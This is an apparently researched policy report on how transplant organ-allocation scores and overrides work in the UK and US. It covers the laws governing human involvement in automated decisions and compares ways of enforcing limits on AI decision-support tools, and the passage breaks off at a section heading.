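In November 2023, the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that a score would determine her priority. Her liver doctors knew very little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually saw how the score treated younger patients by using an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison had built with his team.

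Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score over the previous three financial years, and another 285 in that age group through other routes.

The reply shows that Trivedi's statement was too strong. The 133 transplants come to about 44 a year, out of roughly 330 a year for patients of all ages. But the reply did not address the more important complaint, that younger patients had to be much sicker than older ones to get an offer. Assessing that complaint would also require knowing how ill the patients who received transplants were and how many others were still waiting.

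The 285 other transplants suggest that routes outside the score partly made up for its effect on younger people, though they also include emergencies and other cases in which a centre did not simply choose the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement by a charity for people with the bile-duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, calls livers from circulatory-death donors a lifeline for some of its patients, because their doctors can consider needs that the score misses. Most of these patients are diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. Such livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to POL196, so a young patient who depends on a doctor's discretion may get a transplant, but with a riskier liver.

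### How the score mishandled cancer

The score's treatment of liver cancer was a mistake, unlike the age effect, which followed from a debatable choice. If a patient with chronic liver disease developed a tumour, the formula raised its prediction of how long they would live without a transplant, so their priority fell. In the scheme's first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

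In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (The Lancet, 2023), Attia, Rowe and Harrison drew attention to the problem and argued for more transparency. The error probably arose because the score used two sets of models, one fitted to patients with cancer and one to patients without it. The cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, and the formula wrongly applied that advantage to anyone who developed a tumour. Each set of models could look sensible on its own, so the error became obvious only when someone calculated the score for the same imaginary patient with and without cancer.

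The 2022 revision of the weights was a response to this anomaly and left the five-year cap in place. The liver scheme had also had a more ordinary failure in September 2019, when an update for kidney and pancreas offers introduced an untested change. The change altered how many named patients appeared on the match run, and staff took eight days to remove it.

An override would probably have helped in the cancer cases. A doctor who saw a patient's priority fall because of a new tumour would have had good reason to object, and a series of similar objections might have exposed the error sooner. It is less certain that an override would have helped Meredith, because her doctors didn't know enough about the score to challenge it. A local override also takes the liver from whoever was ranked first, perhaps at a hospital hundreds of miles away, and the doctor making it never sees that harm. It would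 be safer to give that power to a national panel that could look at both patients.

The scheme's overall record doesn't show clear success or failure. Before it began, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. Zarrinpar and Orinion (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, note that the score's defenders point to lower short-term mortality on the list before the pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor, but suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally. A simpler national ranking might have achieved similar results.

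### An appeals panel for a different decision

The UK has a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants, but it only decides whether patients who fall outside the standard criteria can join the waiting list. The panel began work in 2011. Each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and four votes are enough to approve a patient.

Between 2011 and 2020, the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 of them. Of the adults who went on to have a transplant, 90% were alive five years later. This is strong evidence that the standard criteria excluded some people who could benefit, and that doctors from other hospitals could identify them.

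Approved patients, though, wait for an offer under the same rules as everyone else on the list, and ten of the 118 adults the panel approved later became too ill for a transplant. Meredith's problem was her rank, which the panel could not change. POL196 refers to "mechanisms" for exceptional cases that its rules do not cover, but the rules do cover low scores.

### What the liver review recommended

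NHS Blood and Transplant set up a review of the entire liver allocation scheme, and a draft of its report was circulating by September 2025. According to PSC Support's response, the draft recommended replacing the benefit score with one based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients with less common conditions would join the same ranking as everyone else, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients and doctors would also have a tool for calculating scores.

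The draft also recommended a process for appealing a patient's priority, which PSC Support wanted introduced immediately. The charity pointed out that patients can't use an appeal unless they can see and understand their score. It also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect, and blamed this partly on the scheme's inflexible design and IT.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the Lancet letter about cancer, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The version of POL196 that came into force that October still used the Transplant Benefit Score, and a late-2025 NHS Blood and Transplant paper for the liver advisory group described changes arising from the review as continuing work. So at the end of 2025, two years after Meredith's case became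 public, the appeal against a low rank was still only a recommendation.

Heart allocation offers a more recent example of correcting a rule for everyone. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and doctors and families had campaigned for the change. A surgeon with an override could have helped only one child at a time, by passing over an adult who had no chance to object.

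### Leaving the match run in the United States

American procurement organisations have often placed organs out of sequence, a freedom British centres lack, although the federal health department says the American organisations have no power to do this. The practice used to be fairly rare. King, Husain and colleagues (2022), in *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, found 1,544 kidneys transplanted after being placed this way between 2015 and 2019, or about 300 a year. Yu counted 4,595 in 2024 alone. The two counts may define the practice somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-fold increase. The New York Times (2025), in *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, reported that, across all organs, staff skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the rate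 of a few years earlier.

King and colleagues found that only 29% of the kidneys for which staff skipped patients had a KDPI of 85% or more, the usual threshold for a high-risk kidney. If staff had made these exceptions only to rescue kidneys that nobody wanted, most of the kidneys should have been of poor quality. Three of the country's 58 procurement organisations made 64% of the exceptions, and two transplant centres received a quarter of the kidneys. Kidneys in danger of going to waste are unlikely to have been so much more common in three regions than in the other 55.

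The patients who benefited tended to be at large centres that accept a high proportion of offers. They had fewer priority points than the patients who would normally have received the kidneys, a difference equivalent to about two years of waiting. The candidates who lost out had waited longer, and most would never have learned that they had been passed over.

Some skipped patients would not have received the kidney anyway, because their surgeons would have declined it. In other cases, a few more hours of refusals might have made the kidney unusable. Measuring how often this happened would require comparing kidneys that staff placed out of sequence with kidneys that they did not, of similar quality and at the same number of hours after recovery. The codes that staff enter for skipped candidates aren't enough to determine whether the kidney was about to be lost.

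The British fast track addresses the same shortage of time but leaves less room for favouritism. After a set event, such as the seventh refusal, every centre is told about the liver at once and has 45 minutes to respond. If more than one wants it, the liver goes to the centre placed highest in the sequence, with priority for the most urgent patients. Centres still choose which of their patients receives it, but allocation staff cannot direct it to a favoured hospital. The system might need changes to work in the United States, which is much larger, and for kidneys, which differ from livers in how long they last outside the body. But it shows that a scheme can speed up placement without letting staff choose whom to call.

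### Enforcement and conflicting incentives

In 2025, HRSA directed the transplant network to write a plan to address out-of-sequence allocation. The health department also became more willing to punish procurement organisations. In September 2025, it moved to decertify Life Alliance, which served the Miami area, citing unsafe practices, poor training and staff shortages. That case was mainly about safety and competence, so it is weak evidence of how severely the government would treat an organisation that was well run but routinely skipped patients.

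Federal policy has given procurement organisations conflicting incentives. Under rules adopted in 2020, the government grades them on how many organs they recover and how many of those organs are transplanted, and the worst performers can lose their territory. An organisation that works down a long match run in order risks losing the kidney and lowering its grade. If it skips ahead to a hospital that usually says yes, the transplant counts in its favour, whoever receives the kidney. Enforcing the sequence more strictly will probably have a limited effect while the grading rewards staff for ignoring it.

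King and colleagues' findings are a warning about overrides in general. The match run's rules had been through public comment and a vote, and they gave weight to patients' waiting time. Staff replaced those rules with their own judgement about which hospital would accept fastest. Each decision may have seemed reasonable under time pressure, but together they diverted thousands of organs from the patients the rules had ranked first.

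### Exception boards for liver patients

For livers, the United States also has a more disciplined form of override, in which a national board can raise a patient's MELD score. The board's members are transplant physicians and surgeons from across the country, according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology*. If Meredith had been an American patient, her doctors could at least have asked for a higher score.

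The board changes a patient's score before any particular liver is available, and the match run then ranks that patient like anyone else with the same score. Board members therefore don't know which patient will lose a liver because of the change, or which hospital will gain one. That makes it harder to use an exception to direct an organ to a chosen person, although a programme can still exaggerate its patient's case.

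Some exceptions no longer need anyone's judgement because their criteria are in policy and the system approves them automatically. OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* calls these "standardized exceptions". In June 2025, subcommittee members discussed extending automatic approval to diagnoses that the board almost always approves (OPTN, 2025). One member suggested including treated liver-cancer patients whose programme reported no remaining tumour.

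This is a good way to learn from overrides. If experienced doctors keep making the same exception, the rule is probably wrong for that group, and changing it helps patients whose own doctors might never have applied for an exception. But an overly generous exception can become permanent. Zarrinpar and Orinion note that critics accuse the American and Eurotransplant systems (the latter covers several European countries) of giving liver-cancer patients too much priority through exception points. Britain's formula gave them too little. Exceptions therefore need to be checked against outcomes, just as the formulas they correct do.

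### Offer filters

American offer filters turn a hospital's past decisions into an automatic rule by blocking offers of the kinds of kidney it has always refused. A British liver centre can do something similar for a single liver. When it declines the liver for the named patient, it can also decline it for everyone else on its list, and it then gets no more offers of that liver. But the surgeon makes that choice after seeing the donor's details, whereas with the American filter the choice is made up to six months in advance, before the donor has died.

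Filters at least apply a published test to every hospital, whereas staff who skip the list rely on their own judgment of which hospitals will accept. The network could estimate how often surgeons would now accept a filtered kidney by letting a small random sample of these offers through and counting the acceptances.

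## What do laws and regulators require of the human decision-maker?

Transplant policy lets the surgeon make the final decision on whether to accept an offered kidney, whether or not software contributed to the offer. The laws on automated decisions come from other fields and bind different parties. In product safety, for example, the European Union's AI Act mainly binds the company that builds a system. Data-protection law binds the organisation that makes the decision, and insurance law binds the insurer. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool that complies with one of these laws complies with the others.

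### The override duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The people who oversee it must be able to:

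- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Every item on Article 14's list is an ability or a state of mind. A surgeon who never presses the override button may agree with every output or may have stopped reading them, and the article does not distinguish between the two cases.

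The same article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. An organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. This rule requires an action that an inspector could check, and Article 14 has no equivalent for health care.

The article also does not say who should oversee the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they need not be doctors. Providers can build the safeguards into the software or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, so instructions to the hospital may sometimes be enough.

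The duty on automation bias looks especially weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that warns surgeons about over-reliance still cannot control how many organ offers a surgeon receives in one night.

### Which hospital systems count as high-risk

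The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in a list called Annex III.

Emergency triage can fall under either the product route or Annex III. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a triage system follows the product route if it is a medical device and meets the conditions for regulated products. Other triage systems come under Annex III, including software that prioritises emergency-department patients without assessing them clinically. A tool that estimates healing times for hospital bed management falls outside the triage category,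 even though its estimates could affect when the next patient gets a bed.

Annex III also covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge eligibility for essential services such as health care. One of the draft's examples is software that prioritises a limited supply of home-care hours. Leaving the final decision to a person does not exempt a system. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk even if the official remains responsible for the outcome, because the answers influence the decision.

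A tool that only summarises medical reports for the official is exempt from the high-risk duties, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition matters because people often use a summary to avoid reading the reports.

The examples for this category do not include organs, but a learned model that ranked patients for a public transplant body would closely resemble the home-care example. It probably could not use the exemption for minor tasks, which does not apply to systems that profile people. A tool that advises a surgeon on an organ offer is more likely to be a medical device. A fixed formula may not count as AI under the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score would be a borderline case if an EU country adopted it, because people chose its form but derived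 its weights from data.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as presuming that providers who market a system, such as a chatbot, for many purposes also intend its high-risk uses, unless they clearly and consistently exclude them. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude them.

### Duties that have not started

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated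 that month.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Selling one unit before the duties begin qualifies the whole model for this exemption, so a company that sold a single triage device in July 2028 could keep selling the identical product to private hospitals for years without meeting Article 14.

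Article 14 may also stop applying directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify the rules on devices. The wording reproduced by CPME (2026), an association of European doctors, would move devices from Section A of the Act's product list to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The EU intends to add corresponding requirements to the laws for each sector later.

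The July 2026 law moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's duties, potentially including human oversight under Article 14. A developer designing an organ-offer tool in late 2026 knows that some form of human oversight will be required but not which law will define it.

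### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the July 2026 law did not change its rule on automated decisions. That rule, Article 22, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

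Article 22 does not depend on whether the software counts as AI, so it can apply to a fixed formula that the AI Act may not cover.

An organisation can't avoid the article by having someone approve every output. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data-protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

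It is harder to identify which step counts as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. The agency withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance.

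The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant would have had to ask for an explanation from a company that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have had no duty to her under Article 22.

### Applying SCHUFA to an organ-offer ranking

Suppose a European transplant body ranks patients for a liver by computer, and its staff must offer the liver in that order. If the first patient's surgeon accepts it, the patient in twelfth place gets no offer. The staff had no power to depart from the ranking, so they did more than draw strongly on it. Under SCHUFA, there is a good argument that the ranking was the decision about the twelfth patient.

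The first of three main objections is that the SCHUFA judgment concerned scores that determine whether someone gets, keeps or loses a contract, and an organ offer is not a contract. A court might limit the judgment to commercial cases. But the gap in protection that troubled the judges also exists in transplantation, where Sarah Meredith's doctors couldn't explain the British score to her.

A court might also find that missing one liver is not significant enough, because the patient keeps his place on the list and nobody is entitled to a particular organ. That reasoning is plausible for a single offer but much less so for a formula that keeps a patient far down the list for years.

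The last objection is that a surgeon made a decision between the ranking and the result. This objection seems the weakest, because she decided only about her own patient. SCHUFA does not settle any of the three objections.

If Article 22 does apply, countries can still use the ranking, but they would need a law that authorises it and protects patients. An existing transplant law might be enough. It's less clear what human intervention would mean in practice. If one doctor overrode the ranking, another patient would lose their place, so a right to see the inputs, correct mistakes and appeal to a panel would suit allocation better. The Court took a step towards such a right in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

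SCHUFA applies more easily to a selection committee. If a European hospital adopted a system like Toronto's, which recommends accepting or declining each candidate, and its committee refused everyone the system declined, the hospital would be close to the position of the German lenders. But even 95% agreement wouldn't prove that the committee was deferring to the system, because both might be recognising the same obvious contraindications. Finding out would require knowing what the committee thought before it saw the recommendation.

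### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that version's Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of software to evaluate characteristics such as a person's health. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

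The Act made it easier to automate many decisions, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. It kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data. Such decisions generally need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Transplant decisions depend on health data, so the looser rules change little for them.

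Whether the limits apply to the Transplant Benefit Score depends on what counts as the decision. A surgeon clearly takes part in answering each offer, but if the computer's ranking is itself a decision, it is hard to find meaningful human involvement in it. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided the case after Brexit.

The Act gives a patient in Meredith's position the right to have a person look at her ranking, and to contest it, only if the ranking counts as a significant automated decision. She could then use these rights without waiting for NHS Blood and Transplant to create an appeal.

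### When the FDA leaves decision support alone

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead considers what software is for. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from earlier that month.

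Software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional or give them recommendations. The fourth criterion does the most to protect the professional's judgement. The software must enable the professional "to independently review the basis" for a recommendation, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

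According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by stating its intended use, the patient population and the inputs it needs, either in the software or in its labelling. The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. MELD would fit this criterion well because a doctor can recalculate the score by hand. A deep-learning model is harder to review because a surgeon can check that the inputs are right and read about how the model was tested, but cannot follow the calculation for her own patient.

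Time pressure can also count against the software, because the FDA's 2026 guidance treats time-critical use as a reason why a professional may be unable to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA used to discuss time pressure mainly under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical", and the National Law Review adds that much of health care might qualify. It also says the agency will consider how automated the software is.

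Answering an American kidney offer within the one-hour limit is time-critical in the ordinary sense of the term, and choosing who gets the last ventilator is even more so. A tool for either task would run a real risk of counting as a medical device, however good its explanations were.

The new guidance is also more lenient toward software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce device requirements against such software. A recommendation to accept a particular kidney may not qualify, because waiting for a better one is often medically reasonable too.

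A tool that fails the test becomes a device that the FDA can regulate, but failing does not make it illegal. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so passing proves little about how the clinician uses it. A surgeon who never opens the explanation does not turn the software into a device.

### Warnings about unsuitable uses

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers the software that holds patients' records. The office that certifies this software issued the rule in 2024. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it. These included the tool's intended role in decisions, such as whether it should inform, augment or replace clinical management, and its "cautioned out-of-scope use", meaning the tasks, situations or patients for which the developer advises against the tool.

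This comes close to a legally required non-decision scope. A developer could use it to warn hospitals not to remove anyone from a transplant list because of a score. But the developer writes the warning, and the rule doesn't require clinicians to read it or hospitals to follow it. The rule may not cover a model that a hospital builds for itself.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these disclosures as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. Clinicians would keep the same authority over patients, but some would lose the only place where a developer had to state which uses its tool was not intended for.

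### Who may refuse to pay

American insurance rules are more specific about the human decision, including who must make it. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. Before such a plan refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise appropriate to that treatment must review the case. The current rules on medical necessity, which have applied to coverage since January 2024, require plans to consider each patient's history, clinical notes and the treating doctor's recommendations.

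The federal agency that runs Medicare told plans in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. But a plan cannot end a patient's stay in a nursing facility merely because software predicted that it should be over, and someone must check the patient's condition first. The agency later proposed more explicit rules on AI but left them out of the final rule it published in April 2025.

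California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers must not let a tool rely solely on data about groups of patients, and must allow regulators to inspect it. When an insurer refuses a request, California law also requires it to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

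The law does not cover Medicare Advantage, which federal rules govern, or the many employer plans that pay claims from their own funds and are largely exempt from state insurance law.

Both sets of rules let software approve care but require a person to make any refusal. This makes sense for insurance, but it would not work for organs, because software that approved an organ for one patient would also be refusing it to another.

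### Being able to decide and having decided

| Rule | Who must hold the decision | What the rule requires | Proof that the person decided | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the hospital or other user | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | None | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with authority to change the outcome | Real involvement, unless an exception applies | The organisation must be able to show it complied | In force since 2018 |
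| UK Act of 2025 | A person; no profession named | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies | The organisation must be able to show it complied | In force since February 2026 |
| FDA guidance | The health professional using the software | Ability to review the basis of a recommendation | None | Current version dates from January 2026 |
| Certification rule | The user of the records software | Access to warnings about unsuitable uses | None | Began January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
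| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Review before a refusal | A review must happen, but with no test of its depth | In force since January 2024 |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent professional | A decision that considers the patient's own case | The refusal must name the person responsible | In force since January 2025 |

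Data-protection law comes closest to requiring proof of human involvement, because an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The European authorities advise organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when assessing a high-risk process before using it. But this record describes how decisions are supposed to be made, so it would not show whether a committee read a particular patient's file before refusing that patient.

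The insurance rules require human action for a refusal to be lawful, but a signature is weak evidence that the reviewer thought about the case. Journalists have reported on insurers' doctors who signed refusals within seconds. An insurer or hospital could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by having its software log which records the reviewer opened and for how long, and ask for a provisional decision before showing the recommendation. None of the seven rules specifically requires either measure.

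## How does a written policy differ from a limit built into the system?

Most laws on automated decisions leave hospitals and suppliers to work out how to ensure that a person makes the decision. They can use a policy constraint, which is a written rule that they rely on people or the model to follow. Or they can use a built-in limit, which means designing the software so that it cannot easily break the rule.

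One entry in the invented scope for a kidney-offer tool bars the tool from recommending declining an organ for a named patient. A hospital could enforce this rule in six places.

| Where the rule sits | What makes it hold | Who can change it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol or vendor usage policy | Staff and customers obey it, partly for fear of discipline or losing access | Hospital management; the vendor | Audit past cases and logs |
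| Instruction in the prompt | The model follows the text it receives with each request | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Send many requests and count the breaches, again after every change of model or wording |
| Training | The model has learned to avoid such answers | The vendor, or whoever retrains the model | Send many requests; there is no rule text to inspect |
| Restricted output format | The software discards anything outside the permitted fields | Developers, in a new release | Read the list of fields; feed in forbidden outputs and see whether any reaches the screen |
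| Code that screens requests | The software refuses certain requests before the model runs | Developers, in a new release | Run a fixed set of requests that should pass or fail |
| Permissions | The offer system accepts a refusal only from an authorised clinician's account | The system's administrators | Try to enter a refusal from other accounts, including the tool's own |

Training changes the model itself, but like an instruction, it works only as far as the model behaves as intended. It is therefore less reliable than a limit set by an output format or a permission.

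The rule about declining organs is also a reasoning boundary, meaning a limit on which conclusions a system may form or state. Permissions limit only actions, so a tool that cannot refuse an offer can still display "decline" on the surgeon's screen.

### Protocols and vendor usage policies

A hospital protocol might forbid staff to ask the tool for a verdict on an organ offer. Managers can write such a protocol in an afternoon, and it can cover behavior that software would not detect, such as a coordinator telling the surgeon that the tool rejected an offer when it only gave estimates. The protocol fails when a tired surgeon asks anyway and nobody sees, or when new staff never read it.

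Companies that supply language models add their own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with authority to change certain high-risk recommendations to review them meaningfully before anyone acts on them. These include recommendations about setting waitlist priority and denying or discontinuing a treatment, and customers must tell the patient that AI was involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes medical actions without human review. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans automated healthcare decisions that materially harm a person's rights, unless a human supervises. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* also bans automated healthcare decisions and does not mention supervision, but the ban appears in a list of misleading content, so its scope is unclear.

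The rules on human review would probably not stop a kidney tool from recommending "decline", because a surgeon who reads and considers the recommendation before refusing the kidney has reviewed it. A hospital that wants to bar the tool from making that recommendation has to write and enforce the rule itself.

Anthropic's review requirement also exempts models that apply a fixed formula without judging the individual, and internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. It exempts some decisions wholly in a person's favour too, such as granting eligibility for a health service. Like the American insurance rules, this last exemption does not account for other patients, who may wait longer when one more candidate joins a transplant list.

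Vendors can change the limits in a written policy at any time. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which explained an earlier version, applied the human-review requirement only to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A tool that only surgeons saw would probably not have been covered. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company published the new version on 8 October and put it into effect on 12 November. A hospital may therefore have gained a new duty in five weeks without changing its own software.

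A policy can also change while the model stays the same. In October 2025, OpenAI reworded its policy to prohibit customers from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The betting platform Kalshi wrongly announced that ChatGPT would no longer give health advice. OpenAI replied that this was not a new change to its terms, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. OpenAI's health lead added that "Model behavior remains unchanged", as quoted in Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. The law firm Baker Donelson likewise told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for medical advice as before.

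Vendors have reasons for writing such rules that do not depend on the model's behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers as a way for model makers to shift liability to users. The policies still have some force, because OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use and can cut off customers who break the rules. But a vendor that examines a hospital's traffic might see the model recommend a refusal and would struggle to tell whether a surgeon then considered the recommendation.

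Customers may not know what a policy requires, either. In a forum post titled *API usage policy*, the developer of an app that uses OpenAI's model as an expert longevity doctor worried about an earlier rule on review by a qualified professional. The app was already becoming popular, so people were receiving its advice before the developer knew whether a professional had to check it.

### Instructions and training

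A developer could put the rule "Never recommend that the surgeon decline an offer" in the prompt, the text that accompanies every request to the model. Unlike a list of forbidden terms, this sentence can cover phrasings nobody predicted, because a language model responds to meaning as well as to particular words.

A model may not follow a written instruction, and how often it does varies with the model and the request. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, decided against relying on an instruction for this reason. Aletheia is a diagnostic aid that runs offline on an ordinary laptop, for health workers in places such as rural Uganda. They adapted a small language model with about three billion weights, and expected that such a model would ordinarily just answer if asked for the dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a 3 kg newborn.

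Instructions in a prompt are also easy to change without anyone noticing. Kumar and Jha (2026) observe in *The Missing Layer* that individual engineers typically edit these prompts without the review and sign-off they would expect for a change to a production database. As an alternative, they sketch a specification for a tool that advises on drug doses. It requires every recommended dose to cite an approved pharmacology source, and it blocks any recommendation that conflicts with the patient's allergies or current medicines. A clinical safety committee owns the specification, and the medical director and the head of information security must both approve a new version. A hospital could apply the same ownership and approval rules to a one-sentence prompt. It would then know who had approved the wording, but it still wouldn't know whether the model followed it.

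Training avoids some of these problems. If a vendor has trained a model to avoid certain answers, a hospital engineer cannot remove the behaviour by deleting a sentence. But Kumar and Jha point out that nobody can separate the rule from the model's weights to read it, compare versions or trace a particular refusal back to it. The vendor may also change the behaviour by accident when it retrains the model for other reasons.

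A vendor is unlikely to train a general model never to recommend declining an organ, because other customers may want that recommendation. The Toronto selection committee system, for instance, is designed to recommend which candidates to accept or decline.

### Taking the forbidden answer out of the output

With a restricted output format, the surrounding software passes on only certain fields, whatever the model produces. The kidney tool's fields would hold only the estimates that the scope permits. An auditor can confirm in minutes that no field has room for the word "decline", though adding even one free-text comment box would make room for it.

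*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes such a restriction for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and builds a queue for a person to review, and it "may not reject anyone on its own". It has no output that means "reject", but because it plans within a budget, its ranking can still have the same effect. If the money runs out after household 400, household 401 gets nothing unless a reviewer moves it up. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so nothing is known about how reviewers would use the queue.

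*SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) goes further and restricts the conclusions that the system can reach. A language model turns a patient's description into symptoms from a fixed catalogue. A separate program then compares those symptoms with the diseases in the catalogue and ranks the candidates. This program is deterministic, so the same symptoms always give the same ranking. The language model may then explain the result, but it cannot choose or add diagnoses.

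Henry and colleagues tested the system on 42 child neurology cases and compared its answers with the consensus of four specialists. The system ranked the consensus diagnosis first in 30 cases (71%) and among its top five in 37 (88%). Experts wrote the cases, and nobody checked the consensus against what happened to a real patient, so the result is only a first indication of accuracy.

In at least one case, SymptomWise classified a normal pattern as a disease, which Henry and colleagues attribute to the system's focus on disease. The error illustrates a drawback of restricting conclusions in advance. If "this child is well" is missing from the list of allowed conclusions, or is hard to reach, the system will pick a different one.

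Henry and colleagues move authority over diagnosis from the language model to the deterministic program, while calling for clinicians to oversee the result. A kidney tool built the same way could return "decline" through a repeatable calculation and break the hospital's rule every time. The developers also keep the ranking formula secret, so a hospital could confirm that the same symptoms give the same answer but not check how the program reached it.

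### Refusing the request before the model runs

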